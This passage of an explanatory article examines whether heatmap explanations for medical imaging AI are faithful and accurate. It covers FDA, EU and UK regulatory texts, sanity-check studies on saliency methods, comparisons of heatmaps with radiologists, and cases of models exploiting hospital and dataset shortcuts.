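None of this is binding. In FDA guidance, "should" means recommended, and a draft is not yet even the agency's settled view. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the B-list, for documents that the agency's device centre would publish only if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that the agency had since moved it to its top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The guidance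 was still a draft at that point, and its paragraph on explainability had not changed since it was first issued.

### Four criteria from FDA staff

Lago and colleagues address much of what the draft does not specify. Their framework has four criteria for judging an explanation, including plausibility and fidelity.

| Criterion | What it measures | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether similar images get similar explanations | Add noise to the image or rotate it, then compare the maps |
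| Plausibility | Agreement with what an expert would point to | Overlap between the map and an outline of the lesion |
| Fidelity | Agreement with what the model computed | Scramble the model's weights, or delete the hottest region, and see what changes |
| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps clinicians do the task | Clinicians work with and without the explanation |

The framework applies the criteria in this order. The first three need only stored images and a computer, but the fourth needs clinicians' time, so clinicians see only methods that have passed the first three. The results go on a scorecard that also lists the method's name, intended audience, assumptions and known failure cases. The Lunit summaries discussed above do not name an attribution method, so a scorecard would have added at least that information.

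As a demonstration, the FDA team compared two relatives of CAM. **Ablation CAM** switches off one channel at a time and weights the channel by the fraction of the score that disappears. With $z_{-k}$ for the score without channel $k$,

$$\alpha_k = \frac{z - z_{-k}}{z}, \qquad L(i) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(i)\Big).$$

Take the two-channel example from the first section, with the bias set to zero. The score is 2.5. It falls to 1.5 without channel one and to 1 without channel two, so the weights are 0.4 and 0.6. The map is then 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 in the top left cell and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the bottom right. (CAM had the bottom right hottest, so the two methods disagree even here.)

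**Eigen CAM** does not use the score. It finds the combination of channels that accounts for most of the activity in the grid, known as the first principal component, and shows where that combination is active. In the example, channel one dominates because its value of 4 is larger, and only the top left cell lights up. Swapping the weights 1 and 3 would raise the score from 2.5 to 3.5 but leave the Eigen CAM picture unchanged.

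The test images were 150 synthetic mammograms. Half contained a single lesion, whose exact position was known because the images were synthetic. The team had trained the lesion detector on simulated fatty breasts with lesions of 7 mm radius, where it reached a perfect AUROC, and made the test harder by using lesions of 5 mm.

To test consistency, they varied the X-ray dose and rotated the image. The detector's accuracy stayed stable, but the heatmaps changed noticeably on all three measures of similarity. In one published example, they rotated the image 50 degrees and turned the heatmap back for comparison. A patient's movement would cause far less rotation than that, but changes in dose are routine.

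Lago and colleagues see this instability as a weakness of the heatmaps, because an explanation that shifts a lot after small changes to the input is hard to rely on. But the network itself may be unstable. Accuracy is measured over many images, so it can hold steady even if the network changes which evidence it uses in each one, and a faithful heatmap would then have to change too. The consistency test cannot show whether the instability comes from the heatmap method or from the network.

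Ablation CAM did clearly better than Eigen CAM on plausibility, because its hottest area overlapped more with the lesion. It also did better on fidelity. When the team covered the region that Eigen CAM marked as most important, the detector kept most of its accuracy, so it had not depended on that region. Covering the region that Ablation CAM marked reduced accuracy. This is expected from the arithmetic above, since only Ablation CAM uses the score.

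The two tests overlap, so the result is less decisive than it looks. A plausible map is hottest over the lesion, and covering the lesion will naturally make a lesion detector do worse. Telling plausibility and fidelity apart would require a model that relies on something other than the lesion. The paper describes, but does not test, a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the image, much like the one that relied on a hospital's marker.

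That case also exposes a problem with the order of the tests. A faithful map would highlight the background and be rejected at the second stage, before anyone measured its fidelity, even though it had revealed a serious fault in the device. Lago and colleagues say that plausibility and fidelity need independent evaluation, which is hard to reconcile with testing fidelity only in maps that pass for plausibility. The order is defensible for clinicians, the end users they had in mind, since a radiologist halfway through a case can do nothing about how the network was trained, but a regulator would want to see the rejected map.

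The demonstration did not test the fourth criterion, so it offers no evidence that either heatmap helps a radiologist. The paper gives reasons not to assume that more explanation is better. In one experiment it cites, people shown an elaborate diagram of a model's reasoning took on average 140 per cent longer to process it and answer questions, while ordinary heatmaps added no time. According to the paper, misleading explanations have also made clinicians' diagnoses worse.

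The framework is a proposal meant to start a discussion. It has no single pass mark, so thresholds have to be set and justified for each application. A manufacturer can get clearance without running any of these tests on an explanation, except for any location test already required for its device type.

### The shared transparency principles

The FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) jointly published *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), which defines a model's "logic" as information about how it reached an output, or the basis for a decision, and explainability as the degree to which a person can understand an explanation of that logic. The regulators call it "valuable" to share the logic when it is available and easily understood, because it helps people assess an output critically while deciding on a patient's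 care.

For a deep network, it is hard to meet both conditions at once. The weights and activations are available but hard to understand. A heatmap is easy to understand, but a fidelity test would have to establish whether it contains the model's logic. Read literally, the definition excludes an unfaithful heatmap, since such a map gives no information about how the model reached its output. The principles are presented as considerations for good practice and include no check that a heatmap is faithful.

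Regulators are firmer about information that doesn't depend on an explanation, such as known biases and failure modes, confidence intervals, and groups of patients missing from the training data. If a hospital is told that a device was never tested on portable X-rays, it can act on that without knowing how the network works.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, does not mention AI or explanations, but its general requirements cover a heatmap as part of the display. Software must perform reliably and repeatably for its intended purpose, and a diagnostic device must be accurate enough for that purpose. Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking into account the training and experience of the device's users. If radiologists could misread the heatmap, the manufacturer must treat that as a risk. The manufacturer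 also needs clinical evidence for any clinical benefit it claims for the heatmap.

The AI Act addresses explanation more directly. It classes a medical device with AI as high-risk if an outside organisation, called a notified body, must assess it, as is the case for most diagnostic imaging software. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The natural reading is that a device without this ability can omit the description.

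Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid to interpreting the output. A heatmap could serve as such a tool, but so could a well-calibrated probability or a clear description of when the device fails.

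Neither article sets a test for the tool itself. One could reasonably argue that an unfaithful heatmap breaches Article 14, because a person cannot correctly interpret an output using a picture that misrepresents it, but the notified body would still have to decide what evidence to ask for. The Act's separate right to an explanation, in Article 86, offers patients little here because it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Diagnostic devices are usually classed as high-risk because they are regulated products, not because they appear in that list.

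The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, most of the requirements for medical devices come from the Medical Device Regulation. The European Commission has separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 would no longer apply to them directly.

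### United Kingdom

The MHRA has examined explainability in the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and companies work together on problems with real products. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports on a March 2025 session with people from the health service, industry and universities. The main example was OncoFlow, which uses language models to suggest cancer treatments, so the findings don't concern heatmaps directly.

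Some of the MHRA's points about explanation methods also apply to heatmaps. The MHRA says, based on its earlier work, that these methods often don't reveal how a model works and instead give the user something more to interpret, which can increase the risk of human error. Participants worried that too little explanation can lead to blind trust and that too much can overload users. Some also thought that a little knowledge makes users overconfident, and that designers should assume users have minimal expertise. Participants wanted explanation tools to be tested carefully with end users. They suggested that the MHRA develop separate criteria for different groups of users and perhaps endorse a template for written explainability statements.

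The report is more favorable to numerical methods and suggests that techniques such as SHAP can give regulators confidence that a system bases its decisions on real data. That holds only if the SHAP values are faithful to the model, and the report gives no way to check this. Participants considered whether several methods might converge on a trustworthy explanation. However, the methods tested on Chapagai and colleagues' chest radiographs did not all agree, and two methods could also agree because they share a flaw.

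For opaque systems, the workshop report refers to BS/AAMI 34971, a British and American standard on risk management. Where full explainability is impossible, the standard calls for a justification and for measures to reduce the resulting risk. A manufacturer can therefore admit that it cannot explain an output and compensate in other ways, instead of attaching a heatmap of uncertain value.

The workshop report and two MHRA programme reports are not formal MHRA policy. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) collects the pilot's recommendations for changing the rules, and the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* covers seven case studies from the following phase.

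### Would an unfaithful heatmap be caught?

A mammography product might score each breast for cancer and display an Eigen CAM map beside the score. Tumours often appear bright and activate the network strongly, so the map would usually highlight them, even though Eigen CAM does not use the score. Radiologists might find the display easy to read.

In the United States, the company would test the accuracy of the marked locations and run a reader study. The map could do well on the accuracy test, and the scores alone might produce a good result in the reader study. The user testing in the FDA's draft would show that radiologists understand the display as intended. In the EU, the manufacturer would describe the map in its instructions as an aid to interpretation, and a notified body might or might not ask what links the map to the score. British regulators could ask the same question, but the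 Airlock reports would not oblige the company to answer it.

The tests used by Lago and colleagues would probably expose the problem quickly. Changing the weights of the network's last layer would change the scores but not the map. Covering the map's hottest region would be less conclusive because that region often contains the tumour, which also complicated their own experiment.

Before making such tests compulsory, a regulator would have to decide how much fidelity is enough, and none of these texts gives a threshold. The regulator would also have to accept the disputed view that approval should depend on the explanation as well as on the device's performance.

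## Do heatmaps mark the disease and reflect the model's computation?

A radiologist who sees a red patch beside the word "pneumothorax" may conclude that the collapsed lung is under the patch and that the software based its score on that area. Either can be true without the other, so researchers test them separately. In one set of experiments on chest X-rays, the heatmap method that located disease best still produced similar maps after researchers randomized all of the network's learned parameters.

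### Overlap and hit rate

Overlap usually means the intersection over union of the map's hot region and the radiologist's outline. Lunit used this measure for its tomosynthesis product. The hit rate is the share of images in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the outline.

One heatmap can score better than another on overlap with a lesion but worse on hits, where a hit means that the map's hottest point lies on the lesion. Suppose a radiologist outlines a lesion of 2 by 2 cells. A broad map marks a 4 by 4 block that contains the whole lesion, and its hottest point lies on the lesion, so it scores a hit. The block and the lesion share 4 cells and together cover 16, so the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. A tight map marks a 2 by 2 block one column too far to the right. Its hottest point is in the right-hand column, outside the lesion, so it scores a miss. However, it shares 2 cells with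 the lesion and together they cover 6, so its overlap is higher, at 2/6 = 0.33.

Overlap also depends on the cut-off chosen for how hot a cell must be to count as marked, since a heatmap has a value in every cell. If the broad map is hottest over the lesion, a higher cut-off could shrink its marked region to exactly the right four cells and raise the overlap from 0.25 to 1 without any change to the network. The hit rate needs no cut-off, but it depends on only one point in the heatmap.

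Heatmaps tend to get low overlap scores on small lesions, even if the network has found them. If each cell of a Grad-CAM grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, a nodule of 16 by 16 pixels fills at most a quarter of a cell, so a map that marks only the correct cell scores at most 0.25.

### Heatmaps against radiologists

In 2022 Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues published what Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* calls the first comparison of heatmaps with human experts across several findings on chest X-rays. Ridley describes the set-up in *Solving the 'black box'*. The team tested seven methods: Grad-CAM, the related Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They ran each method on three types of convolutional network, with 30 trained networks for every combination. Two radiologists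 with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined ten findings to provide the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree.

Grad-CAM located the findings best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Average overlap was 24 per cent lower. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small findings and those with complex shapes, as expected from a coarse grid. Rajpurkar concluded that heatmaps were not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions.

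*Beyond Diagnosis* (Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues, 2025) reports hit rates from the same study for nine of the ten findings, leaving out support devices, which aren't a disease. Averaged over the nine, Grad-CAM's hottest point fell inside the reference outline 59.9 per cent of the time, against 80.1 per cent for the radiologists. Choosing a square at random from an 8 by 8 grid would have succeeded about 12 per cent of the time. So a Grad-CAM map contains a good deal of information about where the disease is, but its peak was in the wrong place in about two cases out of five.

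The reference outline that a heatmap is scored against is itself a radiologist's opinion. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024) asked two radiologists to draw boxes around the cancer in 856 mammography cases and sorted the cases by how well the boxes agreed. Heatmaps from two AI models matched the boxes best where the radiologists' boxes nearly coincided, and worst where they differed most. Some low scores therefore reflect cancers that experts also find hard to locate.

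### Location in newer models

These results all come from convolutional networks, but many newer models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how strongly each patch should influence the others, a mechanism called attention. Newer architectures don't necessarily produce better heatmaps. In the 2026 study by Chapagai and colleagues, Grad-CAM's hit rate was 0.381 on a vision transformer and 0.575 on a convolutional network, compared with 0.888 for radiologists.

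Transformers designed to locate findings have done better. *CLARiTy* (2025) describes one for chest X-rays that produces its own maps without Grad-CAM. Its clearest gains are on nodules and masses, the findings that cover the smallest part of the image. At a required overlap of at least 0.5, its accuracy on nodules was 15.4 per cent for images 224 pixels wide and 23.1 per cent for images 512 pixels wide, while no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 1.3 per cent. Even with the larger images, the model still misplaced about three nodules in four. On masses it reached 32.6 per cent at the smaller size, against 11.8 per cent for an earlier network at the same resolution.

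Location accuracy fell most when the researchers removed a component that trains the map on overlap, so the model's maps are partly trained outputs, more like detection marks than a Grad-CAM overlay is. Location scores also depend on the rule that draws boxes from the map. When the researchers moved the model to two other image collections, they readjusted only the box-drawing step and left the network unchanged, and accuracy at the strictest overlap improved in both.

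*Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (Müller-Franzes, Khader and colleagues, 2025) compared a transformer's attention maps of 3D scans with Grad-CAM maps from a 3D convolutional network. A radiologist who didn't know which network had produced each map rated 150 maps from each network, split equally among breast MRI, chest CT and knee MRI.

| Radiologist's rating | Grad-CAM, convolutional network | Attention map, transformer |
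|---|---|---|
| Highlights a slice containing the lesion | 37 of 150 | 136 of 150 |
| Points to the core of the lesion | 0 of 150 | 57 of 150 |

The average hides a failure on knees, where the transformer's maps marked the right slice in 47 of 50 cases but the core of the torn cartilage in only 3. The comparison also changed the network and the mapping method together. The transformer classified more accurately, most clearly on knees (AUROC 0.85 against 0.69), so its maps may be better placed partly because the model relies more on the lesion. Only one radiologist rated the maps, so it is unknown how far another would have agreed.

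Researchers can ask general-purpose models for a location directly. Gosai and colleagues laid an 8 by 8 grid over each X-ray, told the model which finding was present and asked for the square that showed it best. GPT-5, then new, was right 49.7 per cent of the time, GPT-4 39.1 per cent and MedGemma, a smaller medical model, 17.7 per cent. All three did worse than the 2022 Grad-CAM figure of 59.9 per cent, though the scoring rules differed slightly. Because the researchers supplied the finding, the squares show only where the model placed it and don't explain a diagnosis.

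GPT-4's best results came from findings with a fixed position. For an enlarged heart, it consistently marked squares in the centre of the image and was right 89.1 per cent of the time. GPT-5's marks varied more from image to image, much as the radiologists' outlines did, but it was right only 72.0 per cent of the time. A model can therefore achieve a high hit rate by marking where hearts usually are, so a fair test of location needs a baseline that doesn't use the patient's image.

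### Scrambling the network's weights

Tests of whether a heatmap reflects the network's computation have to be indirect, because nobody can outline what a network used the way a radiologist can outline a lesion. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers and computing the map again. A network with random weights has learned nothing about the task, so if its map looks like the original, the original can't have shown what the trained network had learned.

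Class activation mapping passes the scrambling test in the two-channel example from the first section, where the map values were 4 in the top left and 6 in the bottom right. If scrambling swaps the weights 1 and 3, the values become 12 and 2, and the hot spot moves to the top left. An edge detector, a simple filter that traces sharp changes in brightness, would fail. It doesn't use the network, so scrambling the weights wouldn't change its output.

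Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a classifier of everyday photographs in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output back to the first, and repeated the test on smaller networks. Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation, which produces crisp pictures by discarding negative gradients at each step back through the network, failed. Its pictures did not change on any of the networks and looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies such a picture by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

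With integrated gradients, the shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative credit stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the scrambling began. This happens because the formula roughly multiplies each pixel's brightness by a gradient. For example, four pixels with brightness 0, 0, 9 and 8 and gradients 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 and −0.4 give products of 0, 0, 1.8 and −3.2. With new random gradients of −0.2, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.3, the products become 0, 0, −4.5 and 2.4. Both maps are blank over the dark pixels and strong over the bright ones, so they look alike if the display shows only the size of the credit. But both bright pixels have changed sign, which reverses whether each counts for or against the class. On an X-ray, the same multiplication would tend to keep bright structures such as the heart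 visible in the map, whatever the network had learned.

A companion test shuffles the training labels instead of altering the weights, so the network can only memorise the labels. Adebayo and colleagues point out that if a map stayed the same after someone randomly assigned diagnoses to CT scans, it could not be explaining how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. When they ran this test on images of handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still gave positive credit to most of the digit, and a person could easily have accepted the resulting map.

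### Four tests on pneumothorax and pneumonia

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) is the most thorough early study of these questions on medical images. None of the eight heatmap methods it examined passed all four of its tests, which used two public collections of chest X-rays, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax and one of 14,863 for pneumonia.

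To measure how well the maps located disease, they treated every pixel as a separate prediction and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of marked pixels that lie inside the radiologist's outline, averaged over all possible cut-offs, so they didn't have to choose one. A perfect map scores 1. As a baseline, they used the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images as the map for every X-ray.

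| Source of the location | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| Best heatmap (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average outline, the same for everyone | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Worst heatmap (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the average outline on either collection. For pneumothorax, Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from the average outline. Smoothed integrated gradients averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image. On the pneumonia images, its maps located the disease better when the network's weights were random than when the network was trained.

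The scrambling test reversed the ranking. Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM passed on both collections, while XRAI failed on both because its maps depended too little on the network to meet the study's standard. A hospital that chose its heatmap method by location alone would have picked XRAI. XRAI may have done well on location but badly on the scrambling test because it tends to mark coherent regions, and a region that stands out on a sick patient's X-ray is often the diseased one.

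The team tested repeatability by training the same type of network twice and comparing the maps, and reproducibility by comparing maps from two different types of network. They measured similarity with SSIM, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no shared structure. On the pneumothorax images, two copies of the trained locator produced nearly the same output (0.976). The best heatmap method, again XRAI, scored 0.643 between two networks of the same type and 0.487 between different types, and the worst methods scored below 0.2 on both. The pneumonia maps were generally more stable, and XRAI's repeatability score of 0.836 was higher than the trained locator's 0.802.

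A high score here doesn't necessarily mean that a heatmap reflects the model's computation. An edge detector would score a perfect 1 because its output depends only on the image, and XRAI may lead partly because its maps depend only weakly on the model's weights. A low score is also hard to interpret. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that two networks need not have the same explanation, and two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the lung. Still, after a routine software update, a radiologist could see the heatmap move while the diagnosis stays the same, and have no way to tell which map to believe.

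### What a pass on the scrambling test means

Studies that scrambled the weights had different results for several methods. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024) repeated the approach on musculoskeletal images in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*. Like Arun and colleagues, they found that no method met all four of their criteria, but a different set of methods passed the weight-scrambling test.

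| Method | Photographs (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pneumothorax (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) | Musculoskeletal (Venkatesh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Input gradients | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Split result | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| XRAI | Not tested | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not among the passes |
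| Guided Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Pass | Not among the passes |

Only Grad-CAM has no failures, and even that depends on how change is measured. When Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network and compared maps of photographs by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two failing methods. Arun and colleagues also used SSIM, but with a more lenient standard. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its map at least as much as switching to a different patient did. Chest X-rays resemble each other far more than photographs do, so maps for two patients may look alike. That would make the standard easier to meet and could explain why guided backpropagation passed.

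*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that an ordinary photograph is a poor test, because the result depends on the data as well as the method. If a picture contains one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce a map of that object. When the study used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Its maps highlighted the object that mattered and differed visibly from those of a random network. The 2018 verdict against the method therefore looks less secure, though the result shows only that the method can work on a simple task built for the purpose.

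Passing the test is a low bar. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A method that added up all the network's weights and used the total to pick a spot on the image would pass, because scrambling the weights would move the spot, but it would explain nothing. A pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way, not that the marked region drove the score, let alone that the map can help readers distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. The Grad-CAM maps of both networks in the 2026 three-site study passed but were almost useless for finding errors.

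### Changing the image instead of the network

Users never encounter a network with random weights, so a test closer to practice leaves the network unchanged, alters the image slightly and checks whether the map changes in line with the prediction. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, did this for seven methods on 191,229 chest X-rays and 7,022 brain MRI images. Despite its title, the study does not repeat Arun and colleagues' test.

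Zhang and colleagues' measure, the prediction-saliency correlation, shows how closely changes in the map track changes in the prediction. A useful map should be sensitive, changing when the prediction changes, and robust, staying the same when the prediction does. On the chest X-rays, the best method scored 0.25 for sensitivity and 0.12 for robustness, where 1 is a perfect correlation. They also tested a commercial vendor's research prototype without access to its internal workings. By altering the images, they lowered its AUROC by 8.6 per cent while the heatmaps stayed the same. Two radiologists shown 270 pairs of X-rays identified the altered images less than 44.8 per cent of the time.

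The drop of 8.6 per cent shows that a prediction can get worse with no visible sign in the heatmap or the X-ray. This is more serious than a failure on the scrambling test, because it concerns a working model and the kind of display a radiologist would see. The figure is not an estimate of how often heatmaps mislead in a clinic, because the alterations were deliberate and ordinary images will seldom contain such well-targeted changes.

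In another test, reported in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Brima and Atemkeng (2024) started with a fully blurred brain MRI or chest X-ray, restored the pixels a heatmap ranked most important and measured how quickly the network recovered its original prediction. ScoreCAM, another relative of Grad-CAM, and XRAI did best overall. On one of the two measures, however, masks of random pixels sometimes outperformed established methods, possibly because randomly scattered pixels reveal a rough version of the whole image, which may be enough for some networks to recover their prediction.

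XRAI succeeded here but failed in Arun and colleagues' experiments, probably because the two tests measure different things. If a network relies on diseased tissue, restoring that tissue will help the network, even if the method that chose the pixels took little account of it. No single score can show whether a heatmap is faithful, and a manufacturer free to choose its own test could probably find one that its heatmap passed.

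### Two explanations for a misplaced map

A heatmap may miss the lesion because it misrepresents the model's computation, or because it accurately shows that the model relied on the wrong part of the image. The location score is identical in both cases, because it compares the heatmap only with a reference for the disease. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* observes that researchers generally don't know what the correct map of the model's computation would be.

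Arun and colleagues illustrate the problem with chest tubes. Doctors insert a tube to drain air from around a collapsed lung, so a tube on an X-ray is strong evidence that the patient has, or recently had, a pneumothorax. A classifier can learn to identify pneumothorax from the tube. But much of the tube may lie outside the radiologist's outline of the trapped air, so a heatmap that faithfully showed the classifier's use of the tube would score badly on location. Low lung volumes and the look of a portable X-ray both suggest a hospital patient, who is more likely to have pneumonia, but neither has a location that an outline of the pneumonia could include.

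An experiment on the model can sometimes separate the two explanations. Suppose a classifier gives a pneumothorax a probability of 0.90, and its heatmap marks the tube. Digitally removing the tube lowers the probability to 0.35, while removing the trapped air instead lowers it only to 0.88. The heatmap was right, and the classifier is using the tube as a shortcut. If the results were reversed, the classifier would be relying on the disease and the heatmap would be wrong. Editing an image can change a network's output for unrelated reasons, so a careful developer would try several kinds of edit on many patients.

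Without such an experiment, the 2022 comparison with radiologists can't measure how badly Grad-CAM explains a model's computation. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident, according to Ridley. Perhaps the model usually relies on the lesion when it is confident and on weaker evidence from elsewhere when it is not. If so, some of the misplaced maps accurately showed what the model used. Good scores are also open to doubt, because a well-placed map may come from a method that marks conspicuous tissue regardless of the model. The systematic review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* accordingly advises treating heatmaps as decision support, not as proof that a model is safe.

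A heatmap that misses the disease doesn't show the radiologist where to look, whether it misrepresents the model or correctly shows that the model is using evidence other than the disease.

### Were heatmaps ever meant to outline lesions?

One defence of heatmaps is that these tests are too strict. Arun and colleagues concede that saliency maps were "not originally intended" for outlining or detecting anything, and Brima and Atemkeng describe Grad-CAM's output as a coarse localisation. On this view, a heatmap only needs to highlight the correct part of the lung, and low overlap with a tight outline should not count against it.

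This is a fair objection to the overlap scores, which penalise any map with large cells. It is a weaker objection to the hit rate, because even a blurry map scores a hit if its hottest point lies on the lesion. Grad-CAM still fell 20 percentage points short of the radiologists on that measure. For a nodule smaller than a cell, some misses will be rounding errors, but rounding can't account for misses on findings that fill much of a lung.

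The defence also depends on users treating the maps as coarse, but the displays encourage them to read the maps precisely. Jiang and colleagues write that many AI tools for mammography offer a heatmap or an annotated image to help radiologists find suspicious areas, and that these displays can also help them report a lesion's shape, margin and size. But the smooth contour of a coarse map can't show a lesion's margin. Lunit also uses colour heatmaps to mark suspicious areas on mammograms. According to Harvard Catalyst, some clinical practices already use heatmaps to check the quality of software that reads chest X-rays. All these uses require the map to mark the right place.

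Visually appealing heatmaps make the problem worse. Arun and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly as an explanation, although its crisp images had persisted when the network was scrambled in a 2018 test. Developers could show the limits of a coarse map by displaying its cells as unsmoothed squares, but the result would be uglier and perhaps harder to sell.

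Arun and colleagues instead recommend using a network trained to locate the disease if the purpose is to show where it is. Their results support this, since the trained locators outperformed every heatmap on both collections. But a separate locator's box marks only what the locator detected, so it can be perfectly placed on a pneumothorax while the classifier bases its score on the chest tube.

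## Have heatmaps exposed models that relied on the wrong cues?

Heatmaps have helped researchers identify shortcuts, which are cues, such as a chest tube, that predict the label in the training data but are not the disease. But in two well-known cases, the researchers already had reason to suspect a problem, because the model did worse at another hospital or because of how its developers had assembled the training images. In an experiment with planted shortcuts, people who had no such warning did not reliably reject the faulty model when they saw its heatmaps.

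### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks with CheXNet's design and tested them on chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. They trained one model on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from those two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

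That drop was the first warning, and the results from the two training hospitals help to explain it. The same model had an AUROC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia in 34.2 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent of NIH's. A model that can distinguish the two hospitals' images can therefore rank most sick patients above most healthy ones without using any information from their lungs.

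Suppose a model gives every Mount Sinai image the same high score and every NIH image the same low one. In the full collections, about 91.5 per cent of the images with pneumonia come from Mount Sinai, and 79.9 per cent of those without it come from NIH. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) \approx 0.86.$$

Zech and colleagues ran this trivial model on their test images, and it scored 0.861, higher than the real network scored within either hospital.

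They then showed that networks exploit the difference. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. With equal rates of pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, it rose to 0.899 on images from the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. These results, which did not require a heatmap, are strong evidence of a shortcut.

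The heatmaps showed only which parts of an X-ray reveal the hospital. The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, which it did correctly for 99.95 per cent of NIH images, and computed class activation maps for 100 of those images. The corners of the image contributed especially strongly to the network's predictions. In individual examples, the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Because these maps explain the network that identified the hospital, not the one that detected pneumonia, they show that the pneumonia model could have used the token as a cue, but not that it did.

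The pictures of the token also make the problem look smaller than it was. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in a map were each enough to identify the hospital as NIH with at least 95 per cent certainty. To make the token stand out, Zech and colleagues had to subtract the average contribution and display only the most influential regions. A developer who saw only those pictures might crop out the token and think the model was fixed, although most of the remaining image would still reveal the hospital.

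Researchers noticed another cue only when they looked through the images themselves, without heatmaps. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 per cent accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text.

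### COVID-19 models that recognised the dataset

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, were suspicious of these results because many of the teams had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

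To reproduce this approach, DeGrave and colleagues combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative ones from NIH. They built a second dataset from two Spanish collections covering the same region, which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. They then trained models on each dataset and tested them on the other. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a doctoral thesis that includes this study, DeGrave (2024) reports that the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other. The models lost 47 and 60 per cent of their performance above the chance level of 0.5.

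The external test revealed a problem but not its cause. The team computed heatmaps with expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images instead of using one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, the left and right markers, and arrows added for publication.

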